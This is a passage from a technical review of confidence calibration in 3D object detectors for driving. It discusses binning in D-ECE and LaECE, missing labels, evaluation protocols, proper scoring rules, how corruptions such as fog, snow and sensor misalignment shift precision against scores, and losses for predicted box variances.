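Wide bins can hide errors because underconfidence and overconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose 100 detections scored 0.81 include 91 matches, and another 100 scored 0.89 include 79. With ten bins, all 200 fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the average score and the precision are both 0.85, so the D-ECE is zero. With 25 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, the first underconfident by 0.10 and the second overconfident by 0.10. Studies of 2D detectors commonly use 10 bins for D-ECE and 25 for LaECE, so two published figures can differ partly because of the bins.

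Kuzucu and colleagues measured how the number of bins affects LaECE for Deformable DETR, a 2D query-based detector. On COCO, its LaECE was 12.7% with 25 bins and approached the LaACE of 27.1% as they repeatedly doubled the number of bins, up to 12,800. With only a few detections in each bin, LaECE increasingly measures how much individual boxes differ from the average. Even a well-calibrated detector can't predict the exact quality of every box, so the higher figure isn't simply a more accurate estimate of the same error.

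Small bins also contain more random error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector has ten detections scored 0.5. On average five will match, but three or seven matches are not unusual, and the expected gap from chance is 0.12. With 1,000 detections it is about 0.013. A perfectly calibrated class with 250 detections spread evenly over 25 bins would therefore have an expected D-ECE of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a class with 25,000. This random error always biases the result upwards, because a calibration error can't be negative.

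Giving every bin the same number of detections, instead of the same width, evens out the random error across bins. But where detections are sparse, a bin may cover such a wide range of scores that overconfidence at some scores cancels underconfidence at others. Detections from a driving dataset are also not fully independent. One parked car can appear in all of the roughly 40 labelled frames of a nuScenes scene, often with a similar score and the same error. To estimate the uncertainty of a result, evaluators should therefore resample whole scenes rather than single detections.

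### Classes and matching rules

Suppose a detector reports 900 cars and 100 bicycles, and its scores are 2 percentage points too high for cars and 20 points too high for bicycles. Pooling all detections gives a D-ECE of 3.8%, while averaging the two classes gives 11%. Beemelmanns and colleagues average over classes so that common ones don't dominate the result. But rare classes, which have the most random error, then count as much as common ones. Kuzucu and colleagues found much higher errors on LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, than on COCO. After the same type of score correction, LaECE was still about 17% for three LVIS detectors, compared with 7% to 9% for the detectors tested on COCO. Some LVIS classes had only one labelled object in the validation data, so chance may account for part of the difference.

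Calibration error is undefined for a class without any detections, and Kuzucu and colleagues leave such classes out of the average. Suppose nine classes have an error of 5% and motorcycles have an error of 35%, so the average is 8%. If fog lowers the scores so much that no motorcycle passes the detection threshold, and the other errors stay the same, the average falls to 5%.

If only 36 of the 42 matches scored 0.9 and 6 of the 12 scored 0.3 in the worked example were within 1 m, a 1 m matching rule would double the D-ECE from 0.12 to 0.24.

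Kuzucu and colleagues argue against averaging calibration error over several matching rules, although such averaging is standard for mAP. A box with an IoU of 0.60 is a match at a limit of 0.50 and a false alarm at 0.75. If its score is p, the error is 1 − p under the first rule and p under the second, so the average is 0.5 whatever the score. Bins of many boxes have a similar problem. If a bin's precision is 0.8 under one rule and 0.4 under another, every average score between 0.4 and 0.8 gives a mean error of 0.2. Reporting the error for each rule separately is clearer.

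### Real objects missing from the labels

Precision also depends on the labels. If a detector finds a real car that the annotators overlooked, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm. To measure how often this happens, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each box. Experts also checked a sample of images for objects missing from the original and the new labels.

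| Dataset | Increase in labelled objects | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figures overstate the problem for calibration because they include objects in "don't care" regions, where the original annotators deliberately did not label individual objects. Most of the other missing objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the number missing from the original labels equalled 2.4% of the labelled objects in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO.

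Even so, these label errors can strongly affect the measured precision at high scores. Penquitt and colleagues ranked false alarms by score for Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. Above the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, 57% of the false alarms in KITTI, 38% in COCO and 28% in Cityscapes pointed to a label error, usually a missing or badly placed box. In the worked example, if 9 of the 18 false alarms scored 0.9 were real but unlabelled cars, the precision would be 51/60 = 0.85 and the D-ECE would fall from 0.12 to 0.03. If 12 were real, the D-ECE would be zero.

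Missing labels can only lower precision, so they make every detector look more overconfident than it is, and they can hide underconfidence. A correction fitted to such labels would lower scores that were already right. Penquitt and colleagues examined labels in images, and the rate of missing labels may differ for the 3D boxes in nuScenes. Corruption test sets reuse the original labels, but the effect of a missing label can still change. If a detector no longer detects a distant unlabelled car in fog, it has one fewer false positive, and its measured precision rises.

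### The protocol of Kuzucu and colleagues

Kuzucu and colleagues object that researchers often measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of detections. Average precision typically uses the 100 highest-scored detections in each image, while D-ECE uses only those above 0.3. No deployed system works with both lists. In their protocol, every detector gets its own threshold for each class, chosen on validation data to minimise the localisation-recall-precision error:

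LRP = (false alarms + missed objects + Σ (1 − IoU)) / (false alarms + missed objects + matches).

The sum runs over the matches. A low threshold lets in false alarms and a high one causes missed objects, so the LRP error is usually lowest in between. Average precision can't be used to choose a threshold, because it is highest when the detector discards nothing. Kuzucu and colleagues then report LRP and calibration error for the same detections. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, found 77.3% of the objects with a precision of 89.9% and an average IoU of 81.2%. Its scores differed from the IoU by an average of 19.3 percentage points.

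To measure calibration, the protocol uses versions of LaECE and LaACE that give credit for any overlap. Kuzucu and colleagues explain why with the example of a detected car whose box has an IoU of 0.48. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the ideal confidence score for this box is 0, as if there were no car. Without the threshold, the ideal score is 0.48, so the receiving system can still see that something is there. This change removes an arbitrary cut-off, but the resulting error doesn't measure the same thing as D-ECE.

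The protocol also has rules for data and training. Validation and test images must come from the same source, with separate test sets for corrupted or otherwise changed conditions. Researchers had previously fitted corrections for COCO detectors on another dataset, which made the corrections look weak. One correction left a D-ECE of 14.2% when fitted this way and 1.3% when fitted on COCO images. Poor training can also distort comparisons. On Cityscapes street scenes, with training settings meant for COCO, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8% and Cal-DETR had 8.4%. With larger images and longer training, the figures were 2.9% and 4.0%, so the apparent benefit of Cal-DETR's special training disappeared.

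For driving, the weakest part of the protocol is probably how it chooses the threshold. LRP weights missed objects and false alarms equally, but missing a pedestrian has very different consequences from braking unnecessarily. A team could instead base the threshold on a safety requirement and keep the rest of the protocol.

### An error for each labelled object

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Quantifying the Reliability of Predictions in Detection Transformers*, start from the labelled objects instead of the detections. Detection transformers such as PETR produce hundreds of predictions per image. Park and colleagues found that these detectors usually give one prediction per object a well-calibrated score. Other predictions often have accurate boxes for the same object but very low scores, because training rewards the detector for choosing only one. Including these extra predictions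 distorts D-ECE. But raising the confidence threshold until only a few near-certain detections remain can bring D-ECE close to zero, because D-ECE ignores missed objects.

To compute object-level calibration error (OCE), Park and colleagues take the remaining predictions that overlap each labelled object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and average their class probabilities. They then sum the squared differences between these averages and the true probabilities, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A missed object gets an error of 1. The OCE is the mean error over all objects, and they average the results for IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

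In the earlier single-class example, the detector that reports only one of ten cars, with a score of 0.99, has an OCE of 0.90. The detector that reports ten boxes scored 0.8, of which eight match, has an OCE of (8 × 0.04 + 2)/10 = 0.23. OCE therefore penalises a detector for leaving out difficult objects. It also helps to choose a threshold. On COCO, the best thresholds for four detection transformers ranged from 0.20 to 0.35.

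However, OCE does not count false alarms that overlap no labelled object. The two false alarms in the second case add nothing to it, and neither would a pedestrian detected in a cluster of snowflakes with a score of 0.95. OCE also rewards overconfidence. Raising all ten scores in the second case from 0.8 to 1 would lower the OCE from 0.23 to 0.20, even though only 80% of the detections are right. OCE is better described as a measure of how confidently a detector recognises the objects present than as a calibration error.

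Park and colleagues tested whether calibration measures rank four detectors in the same order as a reference based on the best-fitting prediction for each object. OCE had an average correlation of 0.95 with this reference, and D-ECE at the usual threshold of 0.3 did almost as well, at 0.93. LaECE with LRP-based thresholds, as in the protocol of Kuzucu and colleagues, had a correlation of −0.85, ranking the detectors in nearly the opposite order. This is weak evidence against that protocol, because the test covered only four detectors and the reference leaves out false alarms.

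### The Brier score and log loss

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, lists two older measures, the Brier score and log-likelihood, as proper scoring rules. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Let y be 1 for a match and 0 for a false alarm. The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)² over all detections. Log loss, the negative of the log-likelihood, is the mean of −ln(s) over the matches and −ln(1 − s) over the false alarms. Lower is better for both. If a detection has a true match probability of π, its expected contribution to the Brier score is

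π(1 − s)² + (1 − π)s² = (s − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is zero only if the score equals π. The second is small when π is close to 0 or 1, so it rewards a detector for separating matches from false alarms. Applied to the worked example, the measures give these results:

| Scores | D-ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.234 | 0.703 |
| Corrected scores, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
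| The same score, 0.54, for all 100 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.690 |
| Original scores plus 300 detections at 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.073 | 0.249 |

D-ECE is zero for both the corrected scores and the useless constant score of 0.54. The corrected scores do best on both the Brier score and log loss. The original scores do better than the constant on the Brier score but worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Each of the 18 false alarms scored 0.9 adds 2.30 to the log loss before averaging, and a single false alarm with a score of 1 would make it infinite.

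The last row shows that padding also improves both of these measures. Both leave out missed objects and count the detection of an unlabelled car as a false alarm. They combine calibration with the ability to separate correct detections from incorrect ones, so a higher Brier score in fog doesn't show which of the two got worse. Evaluators can report them alongside D-ECE on the same thresholded detections, but not in place of it.

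Proper scoring rules also show a weakness in LaACE. Because it uses absolute differences, it is lowest when the score equals the median quality rather than the average. Among the 60 detections scored 0.9, 42 have a quality of 0.75 and 18 have a quality of 0, so the average is 0.525. Giving them all a score of 0.525 would bring their LaECE to zero, but their LaACE would be 0.315, compared with 0.225 if they were all scored 0.75. LaACE is therefore better at a score far above the average quality. Squaring the differences would remove this bias.

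Gopal's main argument concerns models that express uncertainty about themselves, such as ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Calibration error relies on mistakes averaging out over a large dataset, but they don't if all the predictions share one unknown cause. Suppose a score of 0.7 is the average of a precision of 0.9 if the fog is thin and 0.5 if it is thick. Any one drive will then show a gap of 0.2, however many detections it contains. Gopal concludes that calibration error can lead evaluators to reject a sound model. The score is still too high for a car in thick fog, though, so an evaluation should include enough different drives to show how large such gaps become.

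### Reporting results under corruption

Suppose fog changes the detector's output in the worked example to only 20 detections scored 0.9, of which 14 match, and 80 scored 0.3, of which 24 match. D-ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.04 because most detections now score 0.3, which was already calibrated. Detections scored 0.9 are no more reliable than before, and total matches have dropped from 54 to 38.

Kuzucu and colleagues report a similar pattern for Deformable DETR on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the street photographs. The LaECE of its unadjusted scores fell from 20.3% on the clear images to 18.5% in fog, while its LRP error rose from 57.2% to 69.4%. A result under corruption therefore has to include the clean result for the same scenes, along with the precision, recall and number of detections at the same threshold. A reliability diagram for each condition shows whether the scores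 became too high or too low, which D-ECE doesn't show because it uses absolute values.

Each corruption and severity also needs its own result. If detections scored 0.7 are right 80% of the time on clear days and 60% of the time in fog, pooling equal numbers of them gives a gap of zero. Averaging separately computed errors avoids this cancellation but still hides large differences. For one correction applied to their LiDAR-based detector, Beemelmanns and colleagues report a mean D-ECE of 7.1% under corruption, but the individual values range from 4.4% with points removed to 11.0% with spatial misalignment. That mean covers the six corruptions that affect LiDAR, while the mean for PETR includes darkness and brightness, so the two aren't directly comparable. Separate results also make mistakes easier to spot. For one version of the researchers' own method, the six LaECE values average 7.9%,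 but the table lists a mean of 9.3%.

Readers also need to know the matching distance, the number and type of bins, and how the team handled classes, including those without detections. An interval obtained by resampling scenes would show whether a difference of one or two percentage points is larger than sampling noise. A report should also state which data the team used to choose the threshold and to fit any correction to the scores. If those data included fog, the result does not show how the detector would perform with no prior exposure to fog.

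## How corruption separates scores from correctness

A detector's weights are fixed after training, so it turns features into scores the same way in fog as on a clear day. But fog can change how often those features belong to a real object. Whether the detector becomes overconfident or underconfident depends on how the corruption changes the numbers of correct and false detections at each score.

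### Precision at a given score

Consider all detections above the detection threshold. Let r be the share that match a labelled object, f₁(s) the density of scores among the matches, and f₀(s) the density of scores among the false detections. A density is a share per unit of score, so a narrow range of width w around s contains a share w·f₁(s) of the matches. Out of n detections, that range holds n·r·w·f₁(s) matches and n·(1 − r)·w·f₀(s) false detections. Precision is the number of matches divided by the total, and n and w cancel:

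π(s) = r·f₁(s) / (r·f₁(s) + (1 − r)·f₀(s))

Scores are calibrated for matches if π(s) = s at every score. It is often easier to work with odds, the number of matches per false detection:

π(s) / (1 − π(s)) = [r / (1 − r)] × [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

A precision of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that a detection is correct. Corruption can change r, f₁ and f₀, and a calibrated detector stays calibrated only if these changes cancel out at every score.

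Suppose that on clean data from a drive, a detector produces 100 detections with scores near 0.8, of which 80 match labeled objects and 20 are false. Under corruption, the same drive gives 40 matches and 40 false detections with scores near 0.8. Precision for these detections has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so the detector is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Either halving the matches or doubling the false detections alone would have lowered precision to 0.67.

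The simplest case is a corruption that changes r but neither density. If r falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the odds at every score are multiplied by (0.4/0.6)/(0.6/0.4) = 0.44. For a detector whose scores are calibrated on clean data, precision would change as follows.

| Score | Precision on clean data | Precision after r falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
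| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Every score is now too high, and the gap is widest in the middle of the range.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, measured how r changes. They applied 25 simulated corruptions to KITTI and ran eight LiDAR-based detectors on the results. They then sorted the boxes for cars by whether they were correct, touched a real car but fitted it too poorly to match, or touched no labelled object. (A few boxes had the wrong class, so the rows don't quite add up to 100%.)

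| Condition | Correct (r) | Poorly placed | Touching no labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.8% | 9.8% | 46.0% |
| Snow | 35.1% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Rain | 42.9% | 17.4% | 38.5% |
| Random points in the background | 37.0% | 9.2% | 53.5% |
| Randomly deleted points | 43.9% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Deleted scan layers | 42.6% | 10.8% | 46.1% |

Snow and background points lowered r considerably, while deleting points or whole layers hardly changed it. If snow had left both densities unchanged, the drop in r would have lowered the precision of calibrated detections scored 0.8 to about 0.74. Li and colleagues did not report the densities, so the actual change in precision at that score could have been larger or smaller.

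The densities determine how much information a score carries. If f₁ and f₀ grow more alike, the ratio f₁/f₀ moves towards 1 and the precision at every score moves towards r. If the densities were identical and r = 0.4, detections scored 0.9 and detections scored 0.1 would both be correct 40% of the time. The detector would be badly overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones.

A box can also become false without any change in its score. If its centre moves from 1.5 m to 2.5 m from the true centre, it no longer counts as a match under the 2 m rule. When this happens to 20 of the 80 matches scored 0.8, the precision drops to 0.6. In the formula, r falls and f₀ gains detections with high scores.

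Real corruptions usually change several terms at once. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors outside their training conditions, describes detection as a chain in which a network extracts features, proposes candidate boxes, and then classifies and refines them. Changed features lead to different candidates, and the heads that compute the scores then receive different input. Corruption can also change the appearance of both objects and background, which would move f₁ and f₀ together. If the network doesn't propose a box for a pedestrian, improving the heads can't recover that pedestrian. The miss affects π(s) only by removing one match.

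### When scores fall too far

A detector becomes underconfident when its scores fall faster than its precision. Suppose darkness lowers every logit by 1.5, so detections that scored 0.8 on clean images now score 0.47. If 80% of them still match, the scores are 33 percentage points too low. Even if poorer depth estimates turn 15 of every 80 matches into false detections, precision falls only to 65%, and the scores are still 18 points too low.

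The scores of real objects can also fall while those of false detections stay the same. In this example, half of the matches that scored 0.8 drop to 0.3:

| Score | Clean: matches / false | Clean precision | Corrupted: matches / false | Corrupted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 / 20 | 0.80 | 40 / 20 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 30 / 70 | 0.30 | 70 / 70 | 0.50 |

The numbers of matches and false detections are the same as before, so r is still 0.55, and only f₁ has changed. The detector is now overconfident at 0.8 and underconfident at 0.3. D-ECE rises from 0 to 0.18. Underconfidence contributes 0.14 of that because most detections now score 0.3.

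With a detection threshold of 0.5, the system would discard everything scored 0.3, including 70 real objects, and D-ECE would cover only the 60 detections scored 0.8. The detector would appear purely overconfident, with an error of 0.13. Only the drop in matches above the threshold, from 80 to 40, would indicate that many real objects now have low scores.

Camera-based detectors lose recall in bad weather. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried to keep the share of missed objects below 20% on photographs of bad weather, but a single threshold for all conditions failed in fog. This failure is consistent with fog lowering the scores of real objects, but it does not establish underconfidence. The detector could also have produced no boxes for those objects, and the precision of the remaining detections may have fallen too.

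### Darkness, lost beams, snow and misalignment

The formula helps to predict what particular corruptions will do. The predictions about scores below are inferences, because the available measurements mostly concern accuracy.

The lost contrast in dark images should lower the scores of real objects. In the best case, false detections also score lower and the boxes stay in place, so the detector tends to be underconfident. But the detector may also misjudge depth, for example by recognising a car from its lights but placing it 3 m too far away, and it can then give a high score to a box that doesn't match the car's position. Both effects can occur in the same image, with underconfidence for dim pedestrians and overconfidence for bright but poorly located cars. Accuracy certainly falls at night. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026)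 reports drops of up to 62.9% for 2D detectors.

After a LiDAR loses beams, a nearby car still has plenty of points, so its score may barely change. A distant pedestrian might have only two or three points left, and so might a post or a bush. The detector then has little information to tell them apart, so f₁ and f₀ should overlap more for small and distant objects. Whether this leads to overconfidence depends on whether the scores also move towards r. Li and colleagues found only a slight fall in r when they deleted scan layers, but their deletions were mild, lowering the detectors' AP for cars by 3.2 points.

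If clusters of false points from snow get high scores, f₀ rises at those scores and the detector becomes overconfident. This is the usual explanation of why false returns are dangerous. The results with random background points support part of it, since the share of boxes touching no labelled object rose from 46.0% to 53.5%. In simulated snow, however, that share fell slightly and the share of poorly placed boxes doubled. Snow also lowered recall by 36 percentage points but r by only 9. These figures imply that the detectors produced fewer false detections in snow than on clean data, although this is a rough estimate because it uses averages over eight very different detectors. Overconfidence in this kind of snow would come mainly from misplaced boxes around real cars and from lost matches, rather than from boxes where there is no car.

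Sensor misalignment is the clearest case of a score that stays high while its box becomes wrong. If an impact turns the LiDAR by 3° relative to the vehicle, each sweep still shows complete cars on a flat road, as if the vehicle were pointing in a slightly different direction. Nothing in the sweep should lower a LiDAR-based detector's scores, but every box is displaced, and the displacement grows with distance. A turn of 3° moves a box by 1 m at a distance of 20 m and by more than 2 m beyond 38 m. A turn of 1° moves a box by 2 m only at about 115 m.

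Suppose 30 of the 80 matches scored 0.8 are more than 38 m away and their boxes were previously well centred. A 3° turn makes all 30 false detections, so precision falls to 0.5 while the scores stay the same. D-ECE still counts the nearer boxes as correct, but LaECE increases for them too, because a box that is 1 m off has a localisation quality of only 0.5.

*FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) tested four detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard, first with the LiDAR turned by 3° relative to the vehicle and then with the camera turned by 3° in the opposite direction. The misalignment between the two sensors was the same in both tests, but accuracy fell substantially only when the LiDAR had moved. The paper attributes this to the LiDAR's larger role in locating objects. It did not measure confidence scores, but its result suggests that disagreement between camera and LiDAR is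 a poor guide to how far the scores can be trusted, because the same disagreement can be nearly harmless or serious. The paper also describes a car about 100 m ahead on a motorway that appears in the wrong lane. At that distance, a sensor rotation of 2° is enough to cause this error, because it shifts the car's apparent position sideways by 3.5 m.

A sequence of sweeps contains evidence of the fault, but a detector that scores each sweep separately can't use it. When the vehicle drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight towards it in the LiDAR data. If the LiDAR has turned, they also appear to drift sideways. Tahiraj and colleagues trained a network to recognise the drift caused by rotation errors between 0.5° and 5°.

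### Calibration error measured on corrupted data

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how much corruption raises the calibration error of uncorrected scores. They trained PETR and their LiDAR-based detector, which they label SECOND after its encoder, on clean nuScenes data for 32 epochs. They then tested both on MultiCorrupt versions of the validation scenes with snow, fog and motion blur. They also tested PETR under the brightness and darkness corruptions, and the LiDAR-based detector with lost beams, removed points and spatial misalignment. The results are averages over these corruptions and their three severities.

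| Detector | Measure | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR (cameras) | D-ECE | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| PETR (cameras) | LaECE | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | D-ECE | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | LaECE | 17.4% | 21.6% |

D-ECE increased by about half for both detectors, while LaECE increased by 7% for PETR and 24% for the LiDAR-based detector. A likely reason for PETR's small increase in LaECE is that many of its matches were already far from the true centres. A match 1.5 m off has a quality of only 0.25. If corruption pushes it beyond 2 m, its value falls from 1 to 0 in D-ECE but only from 0.25 to 0 in LaECE.

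The averages reported by Beemelmanns and colleagues contain evidence of underconfidence, although the paper describes uncorrected detectors as overconfident. The lower precision expected under corruption would make them more overconfident. For the LiDAR-based detector under corruption, however, LaECE (21.6%) is smaller than D-ECE (22.5%), which could not happen if the scores were too high in every bin. A match has a quality of at most 1, even when perfectly centred, so the average quality in a bin cannot exceed its precision. Scores above the precision would therefore be at least as far from the quality as from the precision, and LaECE would be at least as large as D-ECE.

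If both measures use the same matches, some of the detector's scores must therefore have been too low. For example, a bin with an average score of 0.3, a precision of 0.5 and an average quality of 0.4 adds a gap of 0.2 to D-ECE but only 0.1 to LaECE. The averages don't show which classes, scores or corruptions were responsible, but uniform overconfidence can't explain the detector's 22.5% error.

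The LiDAR-based detector's D-ECE rose more, but the two detectors faced different corruptions, so this does not show that LiDAR scores are less robust than camera scores. Even corruptions with the same name, such as snow, damage images and point clouds differently. The results also leave out missing cameras and temporal misalignment, two of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions.

Averaging over severities hides how the error grows. A mean D-ECE of 13% could come from errors of 9%, 11% and 19% at the three severities, in which case the scores would remain usable in light fog but not in dense fog. It could also come from 13% at each severity, which would mean the error is as large under mild corruption as under severe corruption. The breakdown by corruption covers only recalibrated scores. Of the six LiDAR corruptions, spatial misalignment still causes the largest errors with every standard correction.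 That fits the prediction that scores do not respond to displaced boxes, but it doesn't show how large the error was before correction.

The results for corrupted data also omit mAP, precision, recall and the number of detections, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from a lower r and how much from changes in the score densities. All the corruptions are simulated. As a test with real data, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained PETR on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. Its uncorrected D-ECE was 10.1% and its LaECE was 26.7%. These figures are closer to the clean results than to the corrupted ones, but the comparison is loose because the detector had different training data. They designed their evaluation because 3D detection had no common benchmark for uncertainty, so few other results can be compared with theirs.

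### Earlier evidence from image classification

Research on image classification shows in more detail how calibration error grows. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as intensity increased.

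Expected calibration error varied widely across the 80 versions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the median was 12.7%, but the error was 5.7% or less in the best quarter of versions and 28.8% or more in the worst quarter. For ImageNet, the median was 10.2%, with 5.7% or less in the best quarter and 16.4% or more in the worst. A single average for either dataset would have hidden this variation, and the averages for PETR and the LiDAR-based detector may hide similar variation.

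Ovadia and colleagues also found that good calibration on clean data does not guarantee good calibration on corrupted data, even after a correction fitted to clean data. Ensembles performed best under corruption on both image datasets, with a median error of 3.7% on CIFAR-10. This advantage has not carried over to 3D detection so far. In the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, ensembles of six had a slightly higher D-ECE than single detectors even on clean data (9.1% for PETR and 16.0% for the LiDAR-based detector), because merging boxes from several detectors caused errors where objects stood close together.

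Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters. With most methods, the classifiers gave confident answers, although every answer was wrong. A false return from a cluster of snowflakes is also outside what a detector saw in training, so it may not get a low score. Detectors have an advantage because they can report nothing, while these classifiers had to choose a digit.

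That difference limits how far the classification results apply to detection. A classifier gives an answer for every picture, so r is its accuracy, and a picture it can no longer recognise still counts as a wrong answer with a score. A detector can miss the object altogether, so its D-ECE may stay the same or even fall as conditions get worse, as LaECE did on Foggy Cityscapes. Calibration error rises steadily with corruption intensity in image classification, which is a reason to expect the same in 3D detection, but only measurements at each severity can confirm it.

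### Heavier snow with better detection

*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) challenges the assumption that detectors perform worse in worse weather. It evaluates five LiDAR-based detectors in real snow, using two winter datasets. WADS-3D, which Yang and Bos created, contains 4,100 labelled frames and about 30,000 cars from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. CADC, a Canadian dataset, has 7,000 frames from a LiDAR with half as many beams. The detectors tested on WADS-3D were trained on clear-weather KITTI data. For CADC, Yang and Bos trained the detectors further on half of the frames, with the falling snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

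Yang and Bos used a filter to count the points that came from falling snow, which made up as much as 28% of a point cloud in WADS-3D. They grouped the frames by this count, with a similar number of cars in each group. AP tended to rise with snowfall on both datasets, smoothly on WADS-3D and less steadily on CADC. The detectors found more of the cars, while the number of false detections fluctuated.

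Rerunning the detectors on the same frames with the snow points removed helps separate the effect of falling snow. On WADS-3D, removing these points raised AP by an average of 6.72%, so falling snow did harm detection, as the usual explanation predicts. On CADC, removing them made almost no difference. AP still rose with snowfall on both datasets after filtering, so something else about the snowier frames made the cars easier to find.

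The best explanation in the data is the number of LiDAR points on each car, which rose with snowfall. The correlation across the groups was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On WADS-3D, the cars in snowier frames were not significantly closer. Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car increases its size and makes its surface less mirror-like. Smooth paint can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, but snow scatters the light in all directions, so some of it returns. Their separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles found both effects.

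The groups contain different streets and cars, and frames with heavy snow may have differed in other ways, such as how many cars were parked, so the correlation doesn't prove that snow cover caused the improvement. An earlier study that Yang and Bos discuss found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow, but it combined datasets from different LiDARs, which could have produced much of the difference.

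Yang and Bos did not measure calibration, and better accuracy doesn't show whether it improved. Suppose a detector has 80 correct and 20 false detections scored near 0.8, and extra points on the cars raise the correct detections to 120. If the false detections stay at 20, precision rises to 0.86 and the detector becomes underconfident at that score. If snowflakes double the false detections to 40, precision falls to 0.75 and the detector becomes overconfident, even though it still finds more cars. Yang and Bos compared AP on the same frames with and without the snow filter, and the same comparison using D-ECE would isolate the effect of the flakes on calibration.

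The study does not change the formula for π(s), but it weakens the case for using snowfall as a measure of damage to the data. A car under a layer of snow may return more points than a clean one, even though falling snow adds false points between the car and the sensor. Snow simulations typically add the false points but omit the layer on the car, so the snow results from MultiCorrupt probably cover only the harmful effects of snow. Yang and Bos examined only cars, and they point out that for smaller objects such as pedestrians, the loss of signal in falling snow may outweigh any gain from snow cover.

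## Calibration of predicted position, size and heading

A detection scored 0.9 can still be 1.5 m from the true centre of a car. Some detectors therefore also predict an error margin for each value of the box. Trackers often use a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of an object's expected position and each new detection, with more weight on the more certain of the two. If the expected position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the detector reports one of 0.1 m, the filter moves its estimate 96% of the way to the new detection. If the detector's errors are really about 0.5 m, the filter should move only 50% of the way, and the extra weight carries more of the detector's error into the track.

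### How a detector learns its own error

Beemelmanns and colleagues added a small network head to both of their detectors. For each box, it predicts a variance for the three centre coordinates and for the length, width and height, and a separate measure of certainty for the heading. (Velocity gets no margin.) A variance σ² describes a Gaussian, or bell curve, around the predicted value. If the prediction is off by e, the training loss is

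L = e²/(2σ²) + ½·log σ².

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density at the true value, without its constant term. The first term penalises small variances when errors are large, and the second penalises large variances. Annotators can't label a variance, so the network must learn it from the errors.

Suppose a network can't tell a group of boxes apart and has to give them all the same variance. Their average loss is E[e²]/(2σ²) + ½·log σ², where E[e²] is the expected squared error. The derivative with respect to σ² is

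−E[e²]/(2σ⁴) + 1/(2σ²),

which is zero when σ² = E[e²]. The best variance is therefore the expected squared error. If half the boxes are off by 0.3 m and half by 0.9 m, the best variance is 0.45 m², a standard deviation of 0.67 m.

The loss is not symmetric around this optimum, and halving the margin raises it more than doubling the margin does. With an expected squared error of 1 m², the average loss is 0.50 at σ = 1 m, 0.82 at 2 m and 1.31 at 0.5 m. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) found that this loss can give 2D detectors wide margins whether or not the box is well placed. The paper proposed using the energy score instead, which is the average distance from samples of the predicted distribution to the true box, minus half the samples' average distance from each other. The energy score penalises wide margins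 more, and the three 2D detectors in the paper had narrower and better calibrated margins with it.

Headings need a different distribution because angles wrap around. Headings of 359° and 1° differ by 2°, but a Gaussian would treat them as 358° apart. Zhong, Zhu and Peng (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss*, used the von Mises distribution, a bell curve on a circle. Its concentration κ is roughly 1/σ² when errors are small, and the loss for a heading error Δ is

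L = log I₀(κ) − κ·cos Δ,

where I₀, a modified Bessel function, makes the probabilities around the circle add up to 1. (The formula printed by Beemelmanns and colleagues contains an extra κ. Taken literally, it would make κ = 0 the best choice for every box before regularisation, so it may be a misprint.)

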